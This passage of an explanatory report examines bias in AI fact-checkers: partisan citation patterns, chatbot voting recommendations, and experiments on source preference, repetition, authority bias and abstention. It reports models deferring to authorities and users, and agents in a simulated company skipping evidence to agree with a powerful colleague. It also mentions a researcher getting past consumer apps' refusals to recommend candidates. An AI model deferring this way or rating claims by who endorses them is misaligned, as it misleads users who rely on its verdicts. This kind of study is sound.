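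"Left-leaning" here describes a site's audience, not the slant of its articles. DeVerna and colleagues used scores based on who shared each site's links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). PolitiFact scored about −0.3. Democrats might share PolitiFact more because it rebuts Republicans more often, and it might do that out of bias or because Republicans make more false claims.

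PolitiFact supplied the claims, the reference verdicts and the curated evidence, and the GPT models cited it more than any other source, so any slant in PolitiFact's ratings would not show up in the scores. DeVerna and colleagues did not compare the models' errors by the speaker's party, so their research establishes that the citations lean but not whether the verdicts do.

The cause of the lean is unknown. The models may be biased toward outlets with Democratic audiences, or the search service may rank those outlets higher. The outlets with the best evidence on these claims may also happen to have more Democratic readers. Researchers could narrow this down by recording every page a search returns, including those the model doesn't cite. If the returned pages lean as far left as the cited ones, the model's choice among them is not the cause, though the wording of its queries still could be.

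### Partisan sites that look like local news

A search could find well-known fact-checks of the claims taken from PolitiFact. But many local races get little independent coverage, and political groups have set up websites that look like local newspapers. Journalists call these sites "pink slime".

NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite partisan news sites, and its analysts published the audit in POLITICO Magazine on 25 September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site. The share was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for both Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. These percentages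 correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Gemini and Meta AI differed by one answer.

Only one of the 168 answers described a cited site as partisan. Another 7.7% figure concerns attribution: that share of the answers mentioned a partisan site in their wording and no other source. Readers could not tell which side a site was on from names such as the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned organisation, is behind the Alaska Navigator.

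Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a search with no political preference would have found them about three times as often, roughly the gap in the audit. The combined 48.2% is also a poor guide to how often chatbots cite these sites in everyday use. If the analysts chose questions because the twelve sites covered those topics, chatbots would cite such sites less often in reply to ordinary questions.

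NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells source ratings and gains if people worry about what chatbots cite. Its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays the ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. DeVerna and colleagues also relied on NewsGuard's ratings, but they found largely the same pattern when they repeated their analysis with a different set of reliability scores.

A separate test by the US broadcaster NPR supports the main finding for ChatGPT. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT cited sites of unknown origin that promote Democratic House candidates, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The sites appeared in 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan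 district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Google's result suggests that chatbots can avoid citing such sites.

A site with no party behind it can still be a weak source. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a small website whose founder used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. If the agents get a candidate's voting record wrong, a chatbot may cite the error as evidence.

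### What Grok and GPT searched for

On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a conversational-AI studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published *Ask a Model to Take a Side*. The studio asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. The answers are recommendations rather than verdicts on factual disputes, so the test is more useful as evidence of how the two models search when given the same question.

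Each model answered three times per race, 1,437 times in total, with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data, gives the counts. GPT chose a major-party candidate 1,111 times, and 97.4% of those choices were Democrats. Grok chose one 1,038 times, and 91.7% were Republicans. Those percentages exclude 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok. GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers.

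Grok and GPT drew on different sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and posts on X in 41%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three.

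GPT searched more often for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more for Democratic candidates and sometimes didn't search for their Republican opponents, while Grok was more likely to look up both. A fact-checker that searched like GPT could find plenty of evidence about a Democrat's record and almost none about the Republican's.

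Parikh then switched search off for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Convovo later ran this version three times on each of the 479 races. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's comes from its search pattern.

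The conclusion about GPT is well supported, since its lean persisted without any sources. The conclusion about Grok is weaker because the figures above come from a version that removed the search tool and added the candidates' names at the same time, so they do not isolate the effect of search. Convovo also ran a cleaner test, which kept the original question and only switched search off, but 林 gives no results for it. A refusal doesn't show which candidate a model would favour. Grok wrote its own queries, so a lean in the model could have influenced the search. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leans they already had. Hidden instructions may also explain Grok's answers, because every request to it included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see.

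The information Grok found seems to have affected its recommendations in some races. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican candidate faced a controversy such as sexual harassment claims. Its sources also depend on the question. In Miyazaki and Thompson's test, which asked for general information about Senate races during the same month, Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. Grok may therefore use very different sources when asked to check a specific claim than when asked for a recommendation.

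OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default". It objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and pointed out that the ChatGPT app declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo had itself reported the app's refusals. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get both companies' consumer apps to answer, and their choices largely matched the earlier results. SpaceXAI did not respond to TechCrunch in time for publication.

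### State-controlled outlets and the language of the question

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets and compared AI citations with web traffic across 77 countries. They measured concentration by squaring each outlet's percentage share and adding the squares, so an equal split among ten outlets scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. In the median country, Grok's citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as web traffic, and Gemini's were 2.08 times as concentrated.

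The systems also tended to favour the same outlets. The median correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if each had independently followed traffic. Two AI fact-checkers that agree on a verdict may therefore be repeating reporting from the same few newsrooms. This is compatible with the small overlap that Miyazaki and Thompson found, because systems can favour the same outlets over thousands of questions and still cite different pages on any one of them.

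Carragher and Carley found no preference for state-controlled outlets in a large set of answers to mainly English prompts. They then analyzed Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions to AI systems with web search. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

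The difference comes mainly from Russia and China, which account for 391 of the 426 citations of state-controlled media in the ten countries for which the paper gives separate figures. Even in Russia, state outlets received only 0.78 times as many citations as expected from their traffic. They look favoured because the ratio for commercial outlets with similar traffic was even lower, at 0.64. When every country counts equally, the preference for state outlets is not statistically significant.

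The topics may also differ, because people who write to a chatbot in Russian probably ask more about Russian domestic affairs than people who write in English, and the questions in Search Arena were not the same in both languages. Carragher and Carley treat their findings on AI citations as hypotheses for further testing. A stronger test would translate one set of disputed claims into several languages and compare the sources. That would rule out differences in topic, but not the influence of any state media in the models' training data.

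### Curated evidence as a remedy

Restricting a checker to vetted sources would keep out sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon. DeVerna and colleagues recommend this approach because their curated summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. They conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and 98% of the time the six retrieved summaries included the one for the claim being checked. The models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict. Removing the verdicts would have tested whether the models could judge the evidence themselves.

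Looking up existing verdicts is still valuable, since people repeat false claims long after fact-checkers have rebutted them. But it worked less well for the most outrageous claims. With both web search and summaries, GPT-4o correctly labeled only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", compared with at least 93% in every other category. It apparently labeled most of the remaining 36% "False", a mild error. Retrieval was also less accurate for "Pants on Fire" claims.

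New claims are harder to check because the database has no entry for them. The models often gave a verdict even when the relevant summary was missing. Curators also choose which claims to check. If they cover one party's false claims more fully than the other's, a checker that relies on their database will catch more of that party's falsehoods, even if every entry is accurate.

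## Which source a model believes when accounts conflict

Even a vetted database can contain contradictory entries. A ministry may give one date for a contract and a newspaper another, and the AI fact-checker has to choose. It may choose the ministry's date because the ministry's page contains better evidence, or because the model gives ministries more weight whatever they publish. Source preference is a change in a model's answer caused only by the name attached to the information, as in the second case.

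Real disputes are a poor test of which source a model believes, because the answer may already be in the model's training data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources.

### A test with invented facts and sources

The team started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, each with attributes such as a birth date or a headquarters. For each attribute, they created alternative values about as plausible as the original, for instance by changing a number by up to 20% or replacing one profession with another. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in only one value. With no sources named, the models chose the alternative value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more believable.

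The sources were of four types: a government body such as the civil registry of a fictional place, a local newspaper, a private individual, and a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. Each model saw the two conflicting tables and a question about the disputed value, and had to answer A or B. The team recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. They repeated every test with the tables swapped, because many models favour an answer based on its position.

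The measure is a subtraction:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Here P(A) is the model's probability for answer A divided by its combined probability for A and B. A positive result means the source on table A added more support than the source on table B.

In an invented example, table A says an architect was born in 1961 and table B says 1964. With no sources, a model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36, so P(A), A's share of the total, is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. The team then attributes 1961 to a civil registry and 1964 to a social media user, and P(A) rises to 0.75. The source preference is the difference, 15 points in favour of the registry. With the order of the tables reversed, the probability of 1961 might rise from 0.42 to 0.55, which is 13 points, for an average of 14. This model favours whichever table comes first, but that bias affects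 both terms of each subtraction, so it largely cancels out.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and dated from 2024 and early 2025.

### Governments first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information marked as having none. Eleven of them preferred both institutional sources, governments and newspapers, to both individual ones, private individuals and social media users. Governments came first in the combined ranking and newspapers second.

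The ranking doesn't show how strong each preference is. For Gemma 3 4B, whether a claim had a source made far more difference than which source it had. Schuster and colleagues report that the model preferred a government source over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4 points.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A checker with this preference could favour a famous commentator's account over that of a little-known eyewitness. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

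Asking a model which source it considers more credible is an unreliable substitute for testing which one it believes when accounts conflict. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences were in the same direction as their behaviour but significantly stronger, and in another 38 they were in the opposite direction.

The team also added a third answer, "Can't be answered". This was the sensible choice when the tables had no sources, since nothing favoured either value, but most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 1.5%. The most cautious model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources, while Qwen2.5 14B's figure rose from 46.2% to 55.9%. Adding this answer left the ranking unchanged in 11 of the 13 models.

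These models answered immediately, whereas many current systems reason first. An earlier experiment suggests that reasoning helps with some subjects and not others. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) attached statements from supposed authorities to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject. In mathematics, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 lost 3 points and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek V3 lost 27. In history, they lost 17 and 18. Political claims are probably closer to the history questions, because a model can't work out what a minister said in 2002 the way it can work out a mathematical answer.

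Tests with invented sources also leave out the effect of reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models prefer some real-world sources to others, sometimes strongly enough to override the content completely. These preferences varied with the model, the task and the way the source appeared. A fixed ranking is therefore a simplification, and particular newspapers may well rank above particular governments. The fictional governments belonged to no real country, so the test cannot detect a preference for one state's officials or for authors of one nationality.

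### How repetition reverses the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next set one government source against social media sources in three arrangements. The results table shows how far each arrangement moved the models on average, compared with setting a single table against another.

| Support for the social media version | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
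| The same two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media version when that table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. The models still preferred the government's version when two users were named above a single copy of the social media table. They responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people who vouched for it.

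A rough calculation shows how excessive this is. In the earlier example, the statistics office had about a 93% chance of being right when it disagreed with a less reliable commentator. If a second, independent commentator with the same record sides with the first, the odds that the office is right become 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or a chance of 89%. The second commentator should lower confidence in the office by about three points, and a copy of the first commentator's statement should not lower it at all.

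People also tend to rate repeated statements as truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces the research on this to a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements over three sessions two weeks apart, with some statements repeated. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. But familiarity can also make people like something more or consider it more important, so the higher truth ratings may be part of a general effect of familiarity. The paper tested language models in simulated social media settings and found that the effects of repetition depended on the model.

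Search results often contain many copies of the same story. Dozens of sites may carry one agency report, and a network of partisan sites can publish one story under many local names. A checker that reads five copies may treat them as five separate confirmations. Repetition can also help governments, because newspapers often reprint official statements. An official claim could then gain from repetition as well as from its source's place in the ranking.

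The team told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, worked better. The team made two copies of Gemma 3 4B and kept one unchanged as a "teacher", which answered conflicts in which no table was repeated. They trained the other copy, the "student", to give the same answers both to those conflicts and to versions with one table repeated. The repeated versions had 80% of the weight in the training objective, and the unrepeated ones had 20%. Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the tests used governments and social media users.

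The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source conflicted with an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the government source conflicted with a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

This is a promising result from one small model. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting the duplicate table would also have worked in their simple set-up, but real articles copy one another partially and with changes. The method also teaches the student model to keep the teacher's preferences, including any excessive preference for government sources.

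### Reliability labels on real claims

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability rating to each source before the model reads it. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran a test on real claims in which they swapped the "high" and "low" ratings but left the source names and evidence unchanged. The main test used 984 claims with evidence from the web.

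One claim was that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B classified the claim as supported, with 95% confidence, when ice.gov was labelled "high". Its output was that there was not enough information when the label was changed to "low".

In the main test, swapping labels changed 7.6% of Qwen3-4B's confident verdicts and 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's. Veri-R1, a model trained to verify claims, changed 20.3% of its confident verdicts in the main test and 50% in one of the other tests. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's figure to 15.0%, although the labels were not part of the reward.

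Su and colleagues argue that a label should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but never its verdict. That standard is too strict for cases like the ICE claim, because a figure from an unreliable site is weak evidence and a checker can sensibly stop endorsing it. They accept that other standards are defensible, so they separately count reversals from "supported" to "refuted" or back. Reversals made up 4.2% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts before the further training and 2.6% after. Reversals are harder to defend, because learning that a site is unreliable is rarely a reason to believe the opposite of what it published.

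The team also trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This cut the number of changed verdicts by 7–35% in four of six tests of the 4B model, but had no detectable effect on the 8B model.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with the user

Developers have worked hard to reduce sycophancy, but a model that has learned not to defer to a mistaken user may still defer to a mistaken document. In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra compared the two in *Authority Bias in Language Models* by adding a wrong answer to trivia questions. Some prompts attributed the answer to "the verified source", while in others the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it.

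In seven of the eight models, the note about a verified source overturned between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of the answers they had previously got right. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, it overturned 0.6%. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of endorsement changed the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
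| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Someone who tested Grok 4.20 only by contradicting it would conclude that it was very hard to mislead. The gap between the effect of the user's endorsement and that of the source's was smaller in the other three models. In Qwen3.5, for instance, the user's endorsement had 85% as much effect as the source's.

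The two prompts differ in more than the speaker, since "verified" implies that somebody has checked and "pretty sure" admits doubt. Kumar and Chopra partly dealt with this by attributing an identically worded claim to either a verified expert source or the user. In the three open-weight models they tested this way, the expert source still had the larger effect, by 20 to 50 points.

They also looked for the difference inside the models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the change in those numbers when a source endorsed a wrong answer to get a "source direction". They did the same for wrong answers endorsed by the user. They could then remove either direction while the model was running. Removing a direction v, scaled to length 1, from the model's internal state h gives h − (h·v)v, which is h without the part that lies along v.

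In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, OLMo-3.1 showed a less clear one, and the result for OLMo-2 was inconclusive. So at least in some models, training that reduces sycophancy could leave deference to sources largely unchanged.

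A trivia question with one planted note is very different from a live fact-check, where the model can look for other evidence. The researchers also did not test whether models still benefited from correct sources after the intervention, so a checker that ignored every source would score very well despite being useless in practice.

### When a powerful colleague is wrong

A source can also affect a verdict by discouraging the checker from looking at evidence. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in October 2026 with AI agents in a simulated company. A payment system had failed for 47 minutes because of a change the company had made, but a colleague blamed an outside supplier. An AI reviewer had to decide the cause and could open up to two records, including logs that showed the colleague was wrong.

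The report contained the same wrong conclusion in every run, and only the identity of the colleague it came from varied. The colleague was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an intern, or an agent with no title. Each identity had 120 runs, 12 with each of ten models.

Reviewers opened 140 records when the report came from the vice-president and between 178 and 182 in the other three conditions. In their final verdicts, they wrongly blamed the supplier in 20.0% of runs when the report came from the vice-president and 1.7% when it came from the intern.

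Nearly all of these errors came from reviewers who had not opened any records. Across the whole experiment, reviewers blamed the supplier in 37 of the 42 runs where they opened no record, and in two of the other 438. The reviewers also seem to have believed what they wrote, since only two of the 120 verdicts in the vice-president's runs contradicted the reviewer's privately recorded view.

Power probably mattered more than prestige. The rate of false blame did not differ significantly between the intern and the lawyer, who had status but no control over the reviewer. In a follow-up of 48 runs, giving the colleague power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while changing the colleague's job title from engineer to vice-president lowered it by 8. The follow-up was too small to be conclusive (p = 0.07 for the effect of power).

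A speaker's rank also affects persuasion in simulated conversations. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher. The higher-status character was more persuasive in all six models, though GPT-5's success rates were only 18.2% for the higher-status character and 15.7% for the lower-status one. A model playing a teacher may give way because doing so fits the role.

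The workplace result has a similar limitation, because the reviewers had a stated reason not to open records that a public chatbot checking a minister's claim does not have. Opening records took simulated time and, when the colleague was powerful, could also hurt the reviewer's career. In the vice-president condition, six of the ten models falsely blamed the supplier at least once. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 never did, while Grok 4.20 did so in two-thirds of its runs.

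Ma and colleagues also tried to fix this by requiring an independent check of the evidence before a verdict entered the official record. They tested the rule on one model, which never blamed the supplier in 20 new runs. An operator of an AI fact-checker could adopt the same rule and require the system to open the underlying records before accepting anyone's summary of them.

### When the institution is a party to the dispute

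There is a good argument for ranking institutions above other sources. A civil registry holds birth records that an anonymous account usually doesn't have. Institutions also tend to have procedures for correcting errors, and something to lose if they publish false figures. If a model knows only the type of each source, it is more likely to be right about a birth date if it believes the registry.

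The ranking experiment covered only disputes over facts like birth dates and building capacities, where nothing suggested that any source stood to gain from a particular answer. In political disputes, an institutional source is often one of the parties, as when a ministry reports on its own performance or denies an accusation. It still has valuable inside knowledge, but it also has a reason to mislead.

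People consider a source's motives when judging its claims. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well AI agents judge the people trying to influence them, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it was privately funded. Ranking sources by type does not account for who funded them.

Ignoring whether a source is judging itself can greatly distort a checker's verdicts. Suppose the statistics office is right only 60% of the time about its own failures, and a single commentator who disagrees with it is also right 60% of the time. The two are then equally likely to be right. A checker that still sided with the office 93% of the time would be relying on the office's accuracy on other questions.

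The ICE claim is a mild example. A reliability label attached to ice.gov applies equally to the agency's published rules and its count of its own successes. The count may be accurate, but a careful checker would want a second source for it.

This weakness could also have a partisan effect. The party in power controls what ministries publish, so a checker that ranks government sources first would tend to favour that party's account of its own record. If another party took power, the checker would tend to favour that party instead. Auditors who tested the checker under only one government could mistake this for a lasting preference for the left or the right.

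Schuster and colleagues do not recommend their ranking as a standard. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that outside interests can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account. Researchers could test whether a model accounts for an institution's motives by keeping their two conflicting tables and adding a sentence to half the prompts stating that the agency would lose money or face an inquiry if the other version were true. A model that accounts for motives should favour the agency less in those prompts. If its answers stayed the same, it would be favouring the agency based on source type alone.

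## What AI fact-checkers say when evidence is thin or new

An AI fact-checker can favor a ministry over its accusers even if it gives ministries no extra weight as sources. This happens if it treats new claims as false by default when it finds little evidence either way. A ministry that denies an allegation usually has years of published reports behind it, while the allegation may rest on one page leaked that morning. A fact-checker that requires documents before accepting a claim will therefore side with the ministry.

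### False, unproven and impossible to check

Suppose a local reporter writes on Tuesday that the housing ministry paid £2 million to a firm owned by the minister's brother. The claim is false if the evidence contradicts it, for instance because the money went to another firm with a similar name. It is unproven if the checker has looked in the likely places and found nothing that settles it. If the checker's search tool is off, or the ministry has not released its accounts, the checker should say that it cannot check the claim.

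A checker that labels a claim "true" when it finds confirmation and "false" otherwise will label the reporter's claim false on Tuesday. If someone asks it to check the opposite claim, that the ministry made no such payment, it will find no confirmation of that either and should label it false too. One of those verdicts must be wrong. People probably ask about the allegation much more often than about the denial, so in practice the rule favors the ministry.

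A search that finds no confirmation is some evidence against a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and d the probability that the search would find confirmation if the claim were true. If false claims never get confirmed, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Soon after the claim is made, d might be 10%, and an empty search would lower a 30% chance to 28%. A year later, after an audit and a lot of press interest, d might be 80%, and an empty search would lower the same 30% chance to 8%.

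*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests language models on this kind of reasoning, allows a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact question. A full list of the ministry's payments would justify "no" only if it covered the right year. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, has a stricter rule. Its checker may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, because otherwise it would treat missing evidence as contradiction and count too many claims as false. That rule is sensible when the evidence is a handful of web pages, but it would stop a checker from using the full list of payments to refute a claim.

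Merging "refuted" with "not enough information" can greatly inflate the reported share of false claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 1,913 claims that language models made when answering questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The annotators found 13.1% refuted and 29.2% without enough information, and set aside another 9.1% as opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. Counting the first two groups as false would raise the reported share from 13% to 42%. The annotators had documents to read for nearly all the claims, so the 29.2% are mostly unproven rather than impossible to check.

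Niwa and colleagues also attach a date to each verdict, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. A checker could correctly rate the claim about the minister's brother "unproven" on Tuesday and "true" in June.

### Llama 3.1 with and without evidence

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how far one model's default changes when it can read documents. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, and 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from professional fact-checks. The model judged the claims first using only what it had learned in training, and then as part of HerO, a fact-checking system that retrieves documents.

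| Verdict | No outside evidence | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

Without documents, the model abstained on 47% of the claims, which is reasonable for a small model that cannot look anything up. With documents it abstained on 2.4%, and most of the drop became "refuted" verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that about three in five AVeriTeC claims are false, so many of those verdicts were probably right. But the two set-ups gave the same verdict on only 31.2% of claims. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier test in which a different model, ChatGPT 3.5, also working from memory, declined to give a verdict on only 1–8% of claims.

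Their second experiment varied the search for evidence. HerO has the model write imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim, then looks for real documents that resemble them. The researchers told the model to write supporting, refuting, or balanced passages. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cited a biography of Jobs, and the refuting one called the story a popular myth.

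The instructions strongly affected which documents the system found. Only 42% of the documents found by either the supporting or the critical search were found by both. For the balanced and critical searches, the overlap was 56%.

The final verdicts changed little. Supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same 4 points. Critical and balanced passages changed no category by more than 0.8 points. These are net figures, so opposite changes on individual claims would cancel out.

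Llama refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write critical passages for only two. Few people would object to its refusal to support "5G causes COVID-19". It also replied that it was "unable to verify" a claim that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country. That may be a fair reason not to support the claim, but it is equally a reason not to argue against it.

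This imbalance could harm claims such as allegations based on leaks, though it did little harm here. The system asked the model for eight passages per claim, and when the model refused any, it refused just over two on average, so the system usually still had some supporting passages to search with. A system that asked for only one passage per claim would have less protection.

### Why caution costs true claims more

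A more cautious model can confirm fewer true claims while still refuting about as many false ones. Pavlíček and colleagues found this pattern in two larger models in November 2026. They gave several models the same prepared evidence, with no search, for 300 AVeriTeC claims, including 105 true and 105 false ones. Qwen 3.5 9B confirmed 72 of the true claims and refuted 74 of the false ones. The larger Qwen 3.5 27B confirmed only 44 but refuted 73, and Google's Gemma 4 31B confirmed 44 and refuted 76. Nemotron 3.5, the most hesitant of the four, did badly on both, confirming 19 and refuting 38.

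This is probably because a checker needs evidence for every part of a claim to confirm it, but can refute it by finding one part wrong. One true claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and gone to prison for eight months. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model and Gemma answered that there was not enough information. A new allegation full of names, sums and dates has many details that the evidence may not cover, and a strict checker can withhold "true" over any of them.

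This result is partly due to the instructions, which called for evidence of the whole claim and which the researchers had developed on the 9B model. A prompt written for the larger model might have produced more confirmations. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

The team then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. These models mostly abstained, unlike the ones that rarely chose "Can't be answered" when two sources conflicted. The 9B model still gave a verdict on 43 claims (32 "refuted") and the 27B model on 21 (14 "refuted"). Most of these verdicts matched the reference verdict, so the models were not just guessing. But a more elaborate checker built on the 9B model gave a "refuted" verdict on the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals, because one passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

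### The missing "true" verdicts

An AI fact-checker that looks for existing fact-checks will find few that confirm a claim. Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts on posts that users questioned in early 2026 with the output of two human systems. About half of Grok's verdicts were "true". In a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations, 8% were "true". That share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

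Fact-checkers mostly choose to check claims they suspect are false. Wisconsin Watch is the exception because it answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its verdicts are "true".

Contributors to Community Notes can write a note explaining that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent the note from appearing under the post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, 27.3% of all notes on those posts. Raters marked them helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. In March 2022, X stopped giving confirming notes statuses based on ratings because raters often thought the posts needed no note. It later restored some statuses, but not the one that allows a note to be displayed.

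Grok declined to answer on only 2.1% of the posts it replied to, but gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts with mixed verdicts, and it rated 100 of the 167 it could resolve as accurate. Grok may therefore be failing to rate some accurate claims as true, as the larger Qwen model did. Some of the replies counted as mixed may also have given a clear verdict, because the model that sorted them used the "mixed" category more often than human coders did.

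A checker that used the professional archive to estimate how often questioned claims are true would start out far too sceptical. Suppose it finds evidence that is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. If it started from the archive's 8%, it would put the claim's chance of being true at 26%, compared with 81% if it started from Grok's 51.4%. It is unknown whether models learn such an expectation from fact-checks in their training data. Grok's figure also depends on its own verdicts, which are not a reference standard, although in a sample Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of its "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

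### When true news looks false

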